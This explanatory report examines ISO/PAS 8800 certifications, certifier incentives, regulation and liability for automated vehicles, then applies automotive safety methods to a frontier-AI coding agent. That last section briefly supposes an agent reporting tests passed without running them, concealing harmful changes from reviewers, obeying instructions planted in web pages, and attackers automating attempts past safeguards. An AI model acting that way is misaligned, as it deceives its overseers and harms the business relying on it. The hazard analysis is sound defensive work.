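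A certifier working outside its accredited scope may be careful, but no accreditation body has checked whether its assessors know enough about machine learning to recognise a weak assurance argument. ISO/PAS 8800 depends on that skill most.

### What the four certificates cover

The German testing company DEKRA certified the AI safety development process of MUNIK, a Shanghai safety-technology firm, which announced the certification on 30 April (MUNIK, 2025).

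Geely Auto, a large Chinese carmaker, announced its certificate on 24 June 2025. According to SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025), SGS-TÜV Saar audited the project several times and concluded that Geely's "newly established safety process architecture" complied fully with the specification. Because the process was new, the auditors probably had few finished products to judge it by.

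The certificate for Dongfeng, a state-owned Chinese carmaker, is similar. TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced on 27 August that it had certified the management processes of Dongfeng's product development and research centre.

Synopsys, which licenses circuit designs to chipmakers, has the only product certificate of the four, also from SGS-TÜV Saar. It covers a design that implements MACsec, a technology that stops anyone from altering data on a car's internal Ethernet network. Suriyanarayanan (2026), writing for Synopsys, announced the certificate on 5 March in *World First*. Suriyanarayanan argues that AI is only as trustworthy as the data it receives, and that a car may brake too late if an attacker delays or changes a sensor signal.

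The MACsec design contains no neural network, and according to DEKRA's *ISO 8800*, the specification applies only to systems that contain an AI model. The design could reasonably count as a supporting part of such a system, but its certificate provides no evidence about whether the network that receives the protected images can detect a pedestrian in them.

Suriyanarayanan also writes that ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on "verified product behavior, not just development processes", and on how a product performs in real-world use. This description goes well beyond the specification, which sets no level of safe performance. Also, a certificate issued before carmakers use the design in their vehicles cannot establish how it performs on the road.

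### Why a certified process can produce an unsafe model

A process auditor checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the important numbers to the developer, so two teams can follow the same procedure and reach very different levels of safety.

Suppose a certified carmaker has a procedure for setting the acceptable miss rate of its pedestrian detectors. One team allows its detector to miss one pedestrian in 100,000 against low sun. A second team, working on a cheaper car, argues that one in 1,000 is acceptable because the driver is still watching the road. Both teams record their reasons and trace the figure to a safety requirement, and an independent colleague approves both. The auditor concludes that the procedure works, although the cheaper car's detector is allowed to miss a hundred times as many people.

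TÜV Rheinland says in *ISO/PAS 8800*, a page advertising its services, that complete verification of AI systems is impossible. It also says that the ISO/PAS 8800 specification leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and that there isn't enough established best practice to guide developers. Auditors have to interpret the specification too, so DEKRA, SGS-TÜV Saar and TÜV Rheinland might not all accept the same work.

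Process certificates also last longer than models. DEKRA's *Certificate ISO 9001:2015* (2025), an ordinary quality-management certificate for a German research institute, is valid for three years. If an ISO/PAS 8800 certificate lasted as long, a carmaker that retrained its detector every three months would deploy twelve sets of weights under it. The certifier would normally return for follow-up audits, but these would again cover the process.

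Process certificates are still useful because a carmaker often has to choose a supplier before the product exists. A certificate shows that an outsider has seen working procedures for specifying data, tracing errors and approving retrained models. But the carmaker also needs test results for the particular weights it installs.

### Four certificates, four firsts

Each of the four announcements includes a claim to be first:

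| Certificate | First in what sense |
|---|---|
| MUNIK | DEKRA's first, in the headline; the world's first, in the text |
| Geely | The first for a carmaker, in one SGS release; the world's first for AI safety processes, in another |
| Synopsys | The world's first for a product |
| Dongfeng | TÜV Rheinland's first |

Most of these claims are compatible because each applies to a different category. SGS's *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification* (2025) is the exception because its claim is broader. MUNIK had announced a certificate for its AI safety development process two months before Geely's announcement, so the other release, which calls Geely the first car manufacturer to be certified, is more accurate.

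Such claims are common in the industry. Synopsys (2024) had already announced an "industry's first" certificate from SGS-TÜV Saar, for the cybersecurity of a processor design. The holder and the certifier both gain publicity from a first, and either can usually find a category narrow enough to make the claim true. Anyone relying on such a certificate is at a disadvantage, because the certifier had no earlier cases to compare the work with.

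### DAkkS did not certify Geely

SGS-TÜV Saar carried out the audits and issued Geely's certificate, but some reports credited the wrong body. MarkLines' *Geely becomes first global automaker to achieve ISO/PAS 8800 certification* reported that the carmaker had "received accreditation" from DAkkS in recognition of its engineering. DAkkS accredits certifiers, laboratories and inspection bodies. It does not audit a carmaker's AI processes, and SGS does not mention DAkkS in either of its releases about Geely.

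The same confusion appears in other cases. KarmActive's *Geely Auto First to Secure ISO/PAS 8800 AI Safety Certification* also attributes Geely's earlier ISO 26262 certificates to DAkkS and ANAB. GAC (2026), another Chinese carmaker, described its certification for an electric drive as "accredited by DAkkS" and named SGS as the issuer. That wording could be correct if the certificate falls within an accredited scope, but the announcement's headline calls it a "DAkkS" certification. Accredited certificates usually carry the accreditation body's symbol, which may explain some of the mistakes.

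The mistake makes a commercial certificate look like a decision by a national authority. A reader of the MarkLines report could conclude that a German public body had examined and approved Geely's AI. At most, DAkkS had examined SGS-TÜV Saar, and that examination may not have covered this specification.

### Who pays the certifier

The developer chooses the certification body and pays its fee, so a certifier that rejects too much work may lose clients to a more lenient competitor. Pedestrians benefit from strict certification but are not the certifier's customers.

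Certifiers also sell other services to the same industry. SGS-TÜV Saar helped shape ISO/PAS 8800 and certifies companies against it. In its brochure, the company offers training, consultancy, safety analysis and certification from a "one-stop-shop", and promises to protect clients against product liability claims "if required". TÜV Rheinland also helped develop the specification, and sells a two-day workshop on it alongside its audits. DEKRA sells training too (*ISO 8800 training course*). A certifier that helps write a vague specification can then charge companies to explain it. However, ISO committees need certifiers' expertise, and there is no sign that anyone made the text vague on purpose.

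The NVIDIA laboratory adds another commercial relationship. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, the laboratory's reports give carmakers confidence that a partner's component meets safety requirements for use with NVIDIA's hardware, and can support a later certification or legal approval. SGS has announced that its CertX brand recognises these reports, and presented the collaboration as part of a plan to earn at least 200 million Swiss francs more from its digital-assurance business in 2027 than in 2023. NVIDIA has some reason to be strict, since an unsafe component would damage its platform, but it also gains when more partners build on that platform.

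The first defence of this arrangement is that few people understand both functional safety and machine learning, and many of those who do sit on the committees. SGS-TÜV Saar employs over 80 automotive safety experts and has issued more than 800 certificates for ISO 26262, SOTIF and related standards. Barring everyone who helped write ISO/PAS 8800 from auditing against it would often leave auditors who know less. Training also gives developers knowledge they badly need.

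Defenders can also point to the impartiality rules, which keep the roles apart. SGS-TÜV Saar cites accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO/IEC 17020. ISO/IEC 17065 lets a certifier sell consultancy as long as it does not advise the companies it certifies. DAkkS lists SGS-TÜV Saar's cybersecurity inspectors as Type A, the most independent category. A reputation for leniency would also hurt the business of a company whose certificates sell because customers trust them.

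These rules work well against the risk that a consultant will later certify its own advice, but they do much less about the pressure created by the fee. A certifier can keep its consultants away from its auditors, follow every other rule, and still hesitate to fail a client who could go elsewhere next year. The accreditation body enforces the rules only within the accredited scope, so they give weaker protection for ISO/PAS 8800 certificates than for ISO 26262 certificates. An outsider cannot tell from the announcements whether all four certificates were deserved, though this does not show that any were undeserved.

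### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped depending on their clients

Some of the best evidence on this kind of conflict comes from a study of industrial pollution in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, as companies seeking safety certificates do.

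The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system in which each factory got a randomly chosen auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from technical colleges repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which random error would not explain. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on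 average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

The experiment shows that auditors who know the right answer may report a different one when the client pays, but not how often this happens in automotive certification. The Gujarat auditors were local firms in a market where fees were low and false reports were common, whereas SGS and TÜV Rheinland have international reputations to lose. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the result does not separate the payment system's contribution to the improvement from that of the repeat measurements.

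A second engineer can check a chimney's particle emissions by measuring them again and comparing the result with the legal limit. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no limit on missed pedestrians, so two assessors who disagree cannot settle the matter by measurement. This makes leniency harder to prove, and could also make it easier for an assessor to be lenient without noticing.

Some of the Gujarat reforms would still work for cars. Carmakers could pay into a common fund, and a second laboratory could rerun a random sample of each detector's tests or relabel some of its images. Those checks produce numbers that two laboratories can compare. Randomly assigning certifiers would be harder, because few are qualified for this work and some may have advised the developer.

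### What an outsider can see

Published certificates are short. DEKRA's quality-management certificate for the research institute, for example, fits on one page and lists the institute's name and address, the standard, a one-line scope, the validity dates, a registration number and the audit report's number. The report, which would show what the auditors examined, is not attached.

The scope line is the most useful part of a certificate for an outsider because it shows whether the certifier examined a process or a product, and in which part of the company. The certificate may also carry an accreditation symbol, which a reader can check against the accreditation body's database. Reading the requirements costs money, as DIN sells *ISO/PAS 8800 Road vehicles* (2024) from €259.90.

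Departures from the requirements are much harder to find. In their announcements about Geely and Dongfeng, SGS and TÜV Rheinland do not state whether there were any. A developer that persuades the assessor to accept a substitute for a requirement can receive the same certificate as one that has met every requirement literally. Synopsys gives customers its assessment report, safety analysis and assurance argument along with the certified design, so they can look for departures. Pedestrians and independent researchers do not receive these documents.

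A list of departures from the standard would reveal much less about a product than its full assurance argument. The Eclipse S-CORE project already publishes which parts of ISO 26262 it omits, and a carmaker could do the same for its detector without disclosing the weights or the images. An outsider who learned that the team had replaced structural coverage with dataset coverage could at least ask how many of the test images showed wheelchair users at night.

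## What regulators, crash investigators and courts examine

A developer that tailors ISO 26262 may have to tell a public authority, though not the public. In the United States, the regulator normally sees a tailoring decision only if it investigates a possible defect. Under UN and EU rules for driverless vehicles, an authority audits the safety documents before it approves the vehicle type. In aviation, a manufacturer needs the authority's agreement before relying on a substitute for an accepted method.

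### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA writes these standards and tests some vehicles after they go on sale, but it does not approve new models. Its 2024 rule on emergency braking, for instance, sets out track tests in which a car must brake for adult and child dummies. A car that brakes in time passes even if its developer measured neither structural coverage nor dataset coverage.

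No federal standard yet covers how well a driverless car must drive. NHTSA began work on one in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The law requires such a standard to state its requirements in objective terms, which makes ISO 26262 or UL 4600 hard to adopt as one, because no laboratory can measure whether a rationale is adequate. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) listed functional safety, SOTIF and UL 4600 as measures for managing risk during development, and all three are still voluntary.

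NHTSA has much stronger powers after a vehicle is sold. A manufacturer must recall vehicles that have a safety defect, even if they meet every federal standard. Companies must also report certain crashes that involve automated driving. NHTSA received reports of 517 such crashes between June and December 2025, and of 787 involving driver-assistance systems. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

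NHTSA can demand internal documents during an investigation, so it might read the carmaker's rationale for using dataset coverage. By then the car may have been on the road for years. Investigators tend to start from crashes or complaints, so they will probably never read a weak rationale that has not yet led to either.

Companies that want to deploy vehicles without steering wheels or pedals face more scrutiny beforehand. Such vehicles do not meet some standards written for human drivers, so the company needs an exemption, usually for at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA's non-binding *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* suggests that applicants describe their safety case, their performance thresholds and the results of any third-party assessments. It gives ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 as examples of relevant standards, but not ISO/PAS 8800. NHTSA publishes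 the applications, but companies can ask it to withhold confidential parts, which would probably include the safety case.

*The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that NHTSA granted commercial robotaxis their first exemption from federal standards in 2026. But a driverless taxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals may meet every federal standard, in which case its developer doesn't need an exemption.

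A voluntary programme called AV STEP would have covered those vehicles too. NHTSA (2025) proposed it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Applicants would have had to submit an independent assessment of their safety processes, including the safety case and conformance to industry standards. The regulator would therefore have seen an outside judgement on tailoring before anything went wrong. NHTSA's July 2026 account of its work on automated vehicles does not mention AV STEP, which suggests the agency has set the proposal aside.

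The Department of Transportation's national strategy, published on 3 September 2026, keeps self-certification and aims to have other countries recognise it. Fischer points out that the strategy creates no new obligations.

### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would go further by barring companies from selling an automated driving system without a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to include the hazard analyses and the manufacturer's own acceptance criteria. The bill's safety-case requirements do not mention any of the four standards.

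The manufacturer would give NHTSA the safety case only on request. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, called this "problematic" at a hearing, according to Smart Cities Dive, because nobody would have to submit the cases routinely. The objection is a good one, because a company that expects nobody to read its safety case has less reason to write it carefully. The bill would also stop states from banning a vehicle whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. Still, a company under investigation could no longer say it had never written one.

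A House panel approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). A separate House bill to renew transport funding, BUILD America 250, would create a federal framework for driverless trucks that also includes a safety case, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Consumer Reports expected Congress to merge the car-safety provisions the committee had passed with the funding bill. On 18 November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the transportation bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

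Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress to require safety management systems, which are the procedures a company uses to find and control risks (letter quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). If Congress agreed, the regulator could examine how a company approves its tailoring decisions, even if it never read the decisions themselves.

### Type approval under UN and EU rules

Under type approval, a manufacturer cannot sell a vehicle type until a national authority has approved it. The authority, or a testing company it has designated, runs tests and examines documents. Other countries in the scheme then accept the approval, so a vehicle type approved in Germany can also be sold in France.

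EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer explains its safety concept, shows how it analysed the hazards, and provides evidence that the vehicle meets its acceptance criteria. The authority audits this material and the company's safety management system, and has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road.

The regulation requires auditors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but does not require the manufacturer to comply with either. An auditor who knows ISO 26262 will probably notice if the manufacturer has left out structural coverage, and can ask why. The manufacturer can answer that the regulation does not require it, so the two have to discuss whether the vehicle is safe.

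The regulation also suggests a numerical acceptance criterion for putting a system on the market, which the standards do not give. The indicative figure is one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that this leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services, but an auditor can still use the figure to check whether the manufacturer's target is lenient.

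On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved two texts on automated driving systems, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe all in favour. One is a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries that use self-certification. According to NHTSA, the draft Global Technical Regulation required a valid safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after deployment, and covered the facilities where the manufacturer tests the system. NHTSA's summary of the draft mentions no ISO or UL standard.

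Neither text has yet changed what companies must do. A new UN Regulation takes effect only after governments have had six months to object, so this one cannot apply before the end of December 2026. By voting for the global text, the United States committed to consider adopting it domestically, but not to adopt it.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises self-driving vehicles. Its safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, and senior managers can be liable too. It also creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The Act names none of the four standards. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

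Type approval shares a weakness with private certificates. The manufacturer can choose which country's authority to apply to, and it pays the testing company, which may also sell ISO/PAS 8800 certificates. Approval can also miss deliberate deception. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed European type approval for years with software that detected the emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

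### Agreement before use in aviation

Aviation authorities publish accepted methods of meeting a rule, but a company may propose another, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls an alternative means of compliance. An airline, for example, must describe its alternative, show that it meets the rule, and get approval before using it.

Aircraft manufacturers do something similar for software. They usually follow the standard DO-178C, which at its strictest level requires a demanding form of structural coverage. To put a neural network in a cockpit and measure dataset coverage instead, a manufacturer would have to describe the substitute in its certification plan, explain how it meets the same objective, and get EASA or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to agree. It would normally seek that agreement early, because a refusal after years of development would be very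 expensive.

DO-178C fits neural networks about as badly as Part 6 of ISO 26262 does. In 2019, a joint group from SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE therefore began work on a standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ED-324/ARP6983. A manufacturer can rely on the standard only so far as the FAA or EASA accepts it. EASA also proposed its own guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

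This arrangement puts the burden of proof in the same place as clause 4.2 of ISO 26262, but a public official decides whether the reason is good enough. The arrangement depends on what that official knows. The FAA delegates much of its checking to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing made a flight-control function on the 737 MAX considerably more powerful during development, and an international panel of regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had not been adequately informed of the changes. The function contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

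| Instrument | What the authority sees, and when | Status in December 2026 | Standards named |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA exemption guidance | A description of the safety case, before deployment | Interim, not binding | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, as examples |
| AV STEP | An independent assessment, on joining | Proposal from January 2025 | Refers to conformance with industry standards |
| SELF DRIVE Act | The safety case, on request | Bill | None for the safety case |
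| UN texts on automated driving | The safety case and management system | Adopted in June, not yet applied | None in NHTSA's summary of the draft |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The safety concept and management system, before approval | In force | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, for auditors |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Evidence for authorisation | Law, with the full scheme planned for 2027 | None |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | The means of compliance, before the company relies on it | Usable only as far as the FAA or EASA accepts it | Aviation has its own, such as DO-178C |

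The EU regulation and the British Act are both older than ISO/PAS 8800, so their original texts could not have named it.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, published its findings in November 2019.

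The car's sensors worked, and the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that her path would cross the car's. In the terms of ISO 21448, this was a functional insufficiency in both the specification and the performance.

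Uber's engineers had also programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because it feared the two systems would interfere with each other.

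Each of these decisions depended on the claim that the human operator would step in, but the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had no safety division, and nobody outside the company had to agree that a single operator was an adequate safeguard.

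Arizona did not review Uber's safety plans before allowing the tests, and NHTSA only invited developers to publish a safety self-assessment, which Uber had not done. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require these assessments and evaluate them. NHTSA is preparing new guidance for developers, but Fischer reports that it will again be voluntary.

### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

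Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published their report in January 2024. The taxi had mistaken the collision for a side impact. It was programmed to leave the traffic lane after such a crash, which is usually sensible because a stationary car can cause another crash. The design did not account for a person trapped under the car. Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

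Cruise's dealings with regulators were worse than the software error. In meetings the next day, its employees played officials a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. According to the report, they intended the video to show what had happened, but a poor internet connection sometimes interrupted it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

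A regulator that relies on crash reports depends on the company to describe the crash. California discovered the omission within weeks because this crash had witnesses and a badly injured victim. An auditor would have to ask for the training data to detect a misleading claim about it in a safety case, since nobody outside the company would have seen the data.

### Waymo on the freeway

California acted faster. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo from freeways, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Several of the company's driverless cars had entered a freeway construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. After the ban, it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city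 streets. By 30 November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The authorities watched what the cars did and restricted them, without anyone needing to read a safety case. Such checking is quick and hard to argue with, but it works only after the public has been exposed to the problem. It also covers behaviour that collision figures miss. In July, federal officials told developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

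Fortune reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is much better evidence about the finished vehicle than any process certificate, because it comes from injury crashes on real roads.

Even so, an average over 270 million miles does not show that every part of the service is safe. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles come from city streets, and a car can handle those well but fail at a freeway closure. The mileage is also too small to establish much about deaths, which are far rarer than injuries. By the formula from the section on SOTIF, even 270 million miles without a death would support only the claim that the death rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the American average for all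 driving. Waymo has also updated its software many times over those miles, so the evidence comes from a series of versions.

### Standards as evidence in court

After an injury, a court may have to decide whether the car was defective. ISO 26262 does not bind the judge, but expert witnesses on both sides can measure the developer's work against it.

In most American states, a manufacturer may tell the jury that it followed an industry standard, and the injured person may point out that it did not, but neither fact decides the case. An appeals court explained why in 1932, in the case of the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*, which lost its barges in a storm after sailing without a working radio. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the judges held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Under federal law, meeting NHTSA's standards likewise does not exempt a manufacturer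 from liability, and the SELF DRIVE Act would keep that rule for its safety case. Some courts give standards even less weight. In 2023, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a decision to keep evidence of compliance with industry standards from the jury in a case about a defective product.

Software development practices have already helped to decide a verdict. In 2007, a Toyota Camry sped out of control in Oklahoma, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing a passenger, Barbara Schwarz. NASA investigators working for NHTSA had looked for an electronic cause of such incidents and found none. At the 2013 trial, the software expert Michael Barr testified that the throttle software broke the car industry's coding guidelines more than 80,000 times and that a single corrupted bit could make the car lose control of the throttle. Koopman also testified for the plaintiffs. The jury awarded $3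 million, and Toyota settled before jurors could decide on punitive damages.

Nobody proved exactly which fault had occurred in that car, so the jury had to infer it. The failure to follow the guidelines made it easier to believe that the software was to blame. A plaintiff could use missing safety work on a pedestrian detector in the same way.

In 2009, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a BMW driver whose side airbags had inflated when the car went over potholes. The court held that a manufacturer must take the precautions that the latest science and technology make possible when it puts the product on the market, and that following industry custom is not enough. A developer could therefore meet every clause of ISO 26262 and still lose in court if research published before the sale had offered a much better way to detect pedestrians at night.

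### What an undocumented departure costs

In a hypothetical case, two carmakers replace structural coverage with dataset coverage, and both their detectors later miss a wheelchair user at night. The first carmaker has a written rationale from before the launch, with the test results and the name of an independent reviewer, while the second has nothing in writing.

The first carmaker can show what it knew and why the choice seemed reasonable. Its written rationale does not guarantee a good result, because the injured person's expert will probably point to the combinations that the team never tested. If the team wrote that it knew night images were missing and launched anyway, the rationale may be the most damaging evidence in the case.

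The second carmaker is usually worse off. The expert can show the jury a requirement that the developer did not meet, and the carmaker has no recorded explanation. Engineers have to reconstruct their reasons years later, after some have left the company, and the other side will suggest that they invented those reasons for the trial. The carmaker also can't easily rely on its claim to comply with ISO 26262, because clause 4.2 requires an evaluated rationale for not meeting a requirement.

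Missing records will carry more legal risk for manufacturers under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The same presumption applies when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement, but not when a carmaker departs from ISO 26262, which is voluntary. However, a carmaker that cannot produce its rationale for departing from the standard may find it difficult to satisfy a disclosure order.

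The directive does not require the injured person to prove carelessness, so a thorough rationale is not a defence by itself. The rationale can help a manufacturer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That argument will be hard to make about wheelchair users, since researchers have published on gaps in training data for years.

Many of these disputes never reach a judgment. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash, so no civil court examined why the company had considered one operator and a one-second delay safe enough.

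## Which parts of these standards can be applied to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Customers use the same trained model to write software, summarise contracts or answer medical questions. The automotive standards start from a description of a function, such as braking for pedestrians. Nobody can write a description that covers all these uses, but a customer who gives the model a particular job can describe that job.

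Suppose an online shop uses a frontier model as a coding agent. An employee types a request, such as "fix the error in the refund calculation". The agent reads the shop's code, edits files, runs commands and searches the web until its tests pass. It then submits the change, and a programmer decides whether to release it.

### Defining the item

The shop can list the files the agent may edit, the commands it may run, the websites it may visit and the people who must approve its changes. It can also exclude systems such as the payment database, as the braking study excluded the parking brake. That study also listed 23 functions, but the shop cannot list everything the agent might be asked to do, because an employee can type any request. The shop therefore has to define the item mainly by the agent's permissions.

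The model's developer does not know its customers' systems, so it cannot define the item. It could instead supply the model as a safety element out of context, with a manual that assumes, for example, that a person reviews every change the agent makes and that the agent cannot access live customer data. The company using the model would then check both assumptions. This approach works for a pedestrian detector because a van maker uses it only to detect pedestrians. But a company can use a general-purpose model for something the manual does not cover, and a hostile user will ignore the manual.

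### Finding the hazards

An analyst can apply the guidewords from the braking study to the agent too. For "more than intended", the analyst might ask what happens if the agent deletes customer records along with an obsolete file. For "no", the analyst might ask what happens if the agent reports that the tests passed without having run them.

OpenAI did similar work on Codex, an early code-writing model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) includes a hazard analysis of the model, which did not always write the code its user wanted. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) turned this into a general procedure that combined tests of the model's abilities with a list of possible harms. The procedure assumed that people would use the model through a particular product, such as the GitHub Copilot assistant. A human expert had to interpret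 and classify the outputs, which took considerable effort. Unlike Codex, which only suggested code, the shop's agent also runs it, so an expert today would have to examine long sequences of actions.

Hostile users need a different kind of analysis. SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse, and carmakers deal with attackers under a separate cybersecurity standard. For the agent, misuse and attacks overlap because both can work through its intended function, carrying out instructions. An employee might ask it to add a backdoor to the shop's system, or a web page might contain instructions that the agent follows as if the employee had typed them.

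### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 rates severity by injuries to people, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). If a coding agent writes code that reads 3 April as 4 March, the error is S0 on a restaurant's booking page but could be S3 in a hospital's prescription system. A business using the agent can rate its own use, but the model's developer would have to rate every possible use or assume the highest severity.

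The scale also stops too early. Its highest class, S3, includes fatal injuries, so one death and a thousand deaths get the same rating. Writing about frontier AI often has the opposite problem of starting too high. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites an influential definition of catastrophe that starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It asks whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only once it reaches that threshold. An agent that wiped out one shop's records would fall far below it.

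A carmaker can estimate exposure from traffic data. A model developer's usage records are a less reliable guide, because hostile users look for dangerous situations on purpose. Suppose a type of request gets past the model's safeguards once in 10,000 attempts. That is rare in ordinary use, but an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9999^10,000). If the attacker then publishes the successful wording, others can reuse it and the original rate no longer holds. The developer could start without an exposure rating, since SOTIF requires an assessment whenever severity and controllability are both above zero.

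Controllability is easier to adapt. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes that vehicle developers record the results of fault injection and observer studies behind each controllability rating, so that a reviewer can trace it. The shop could plant harmful changes among the agent's work and count how many the programmers catch. Catching 95 out of 100 would fall within the 90 to 99% range for C2. But the programmers will probably read less carefully after hundreds of good changes. The planted changes must also be as hard to spot as the agent's own harmful ones, including any that a model might conceal.

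### A level without a failure rate

Google DeepMind and Anthropic already use levels, called Critical Capability Levels and AI Safety Levels, which Feakins and colleagues compare with the integrity levels in ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. The resemblance is partial, because an integrity level follows from a risk assessment of a particular function, while a capability level depends on what the model can do, such as whether it could help somebody build a weapon. The developer then adds safeguards for that level.

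Companies also set the levels differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that these differences make it hard for outsiders to compare requirements or verify that a model has crossed a threshold. The paper derives common thresholds for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm. For AI that automates AI research, it uses the observed rate of AI progress instead. Expected harm combines probability and severity, so the misuse method is closer to the automotive one.

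ISO 26262 would also require a rationale for departing from an established threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checked for something similar when it scored companies' safety policies. One provider scored 0% on the criterion for justifying departures from other industries' risk tolerances, because the evaluators found no sign that it had considered those tolerances. This score isn't evidence about the other companies, but the criterion is good, and any developer could meet it by publishing a page explaining its reasons.

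### Requirements and data

Some requirements on the agent are as precise as any in a car. For example, ordinary access-control software can enforce the rule "The agent must not connect to the payment database." Engineers can write and test this software by conventional methods, and it plays the same role as the battery monitor.

"The agent must not introduce security flaws" is a much harder requirement, because nobody can fully specify what a flaw looks like. The access rules do not help, since the agent needs permission to edit the refund code and can damage it while obeying every rule. Feakins and colleagues consider deriving safety requirements one of the biggest challenges for frontier AI, because it lacks the established regulations and standards that other industries can start from.

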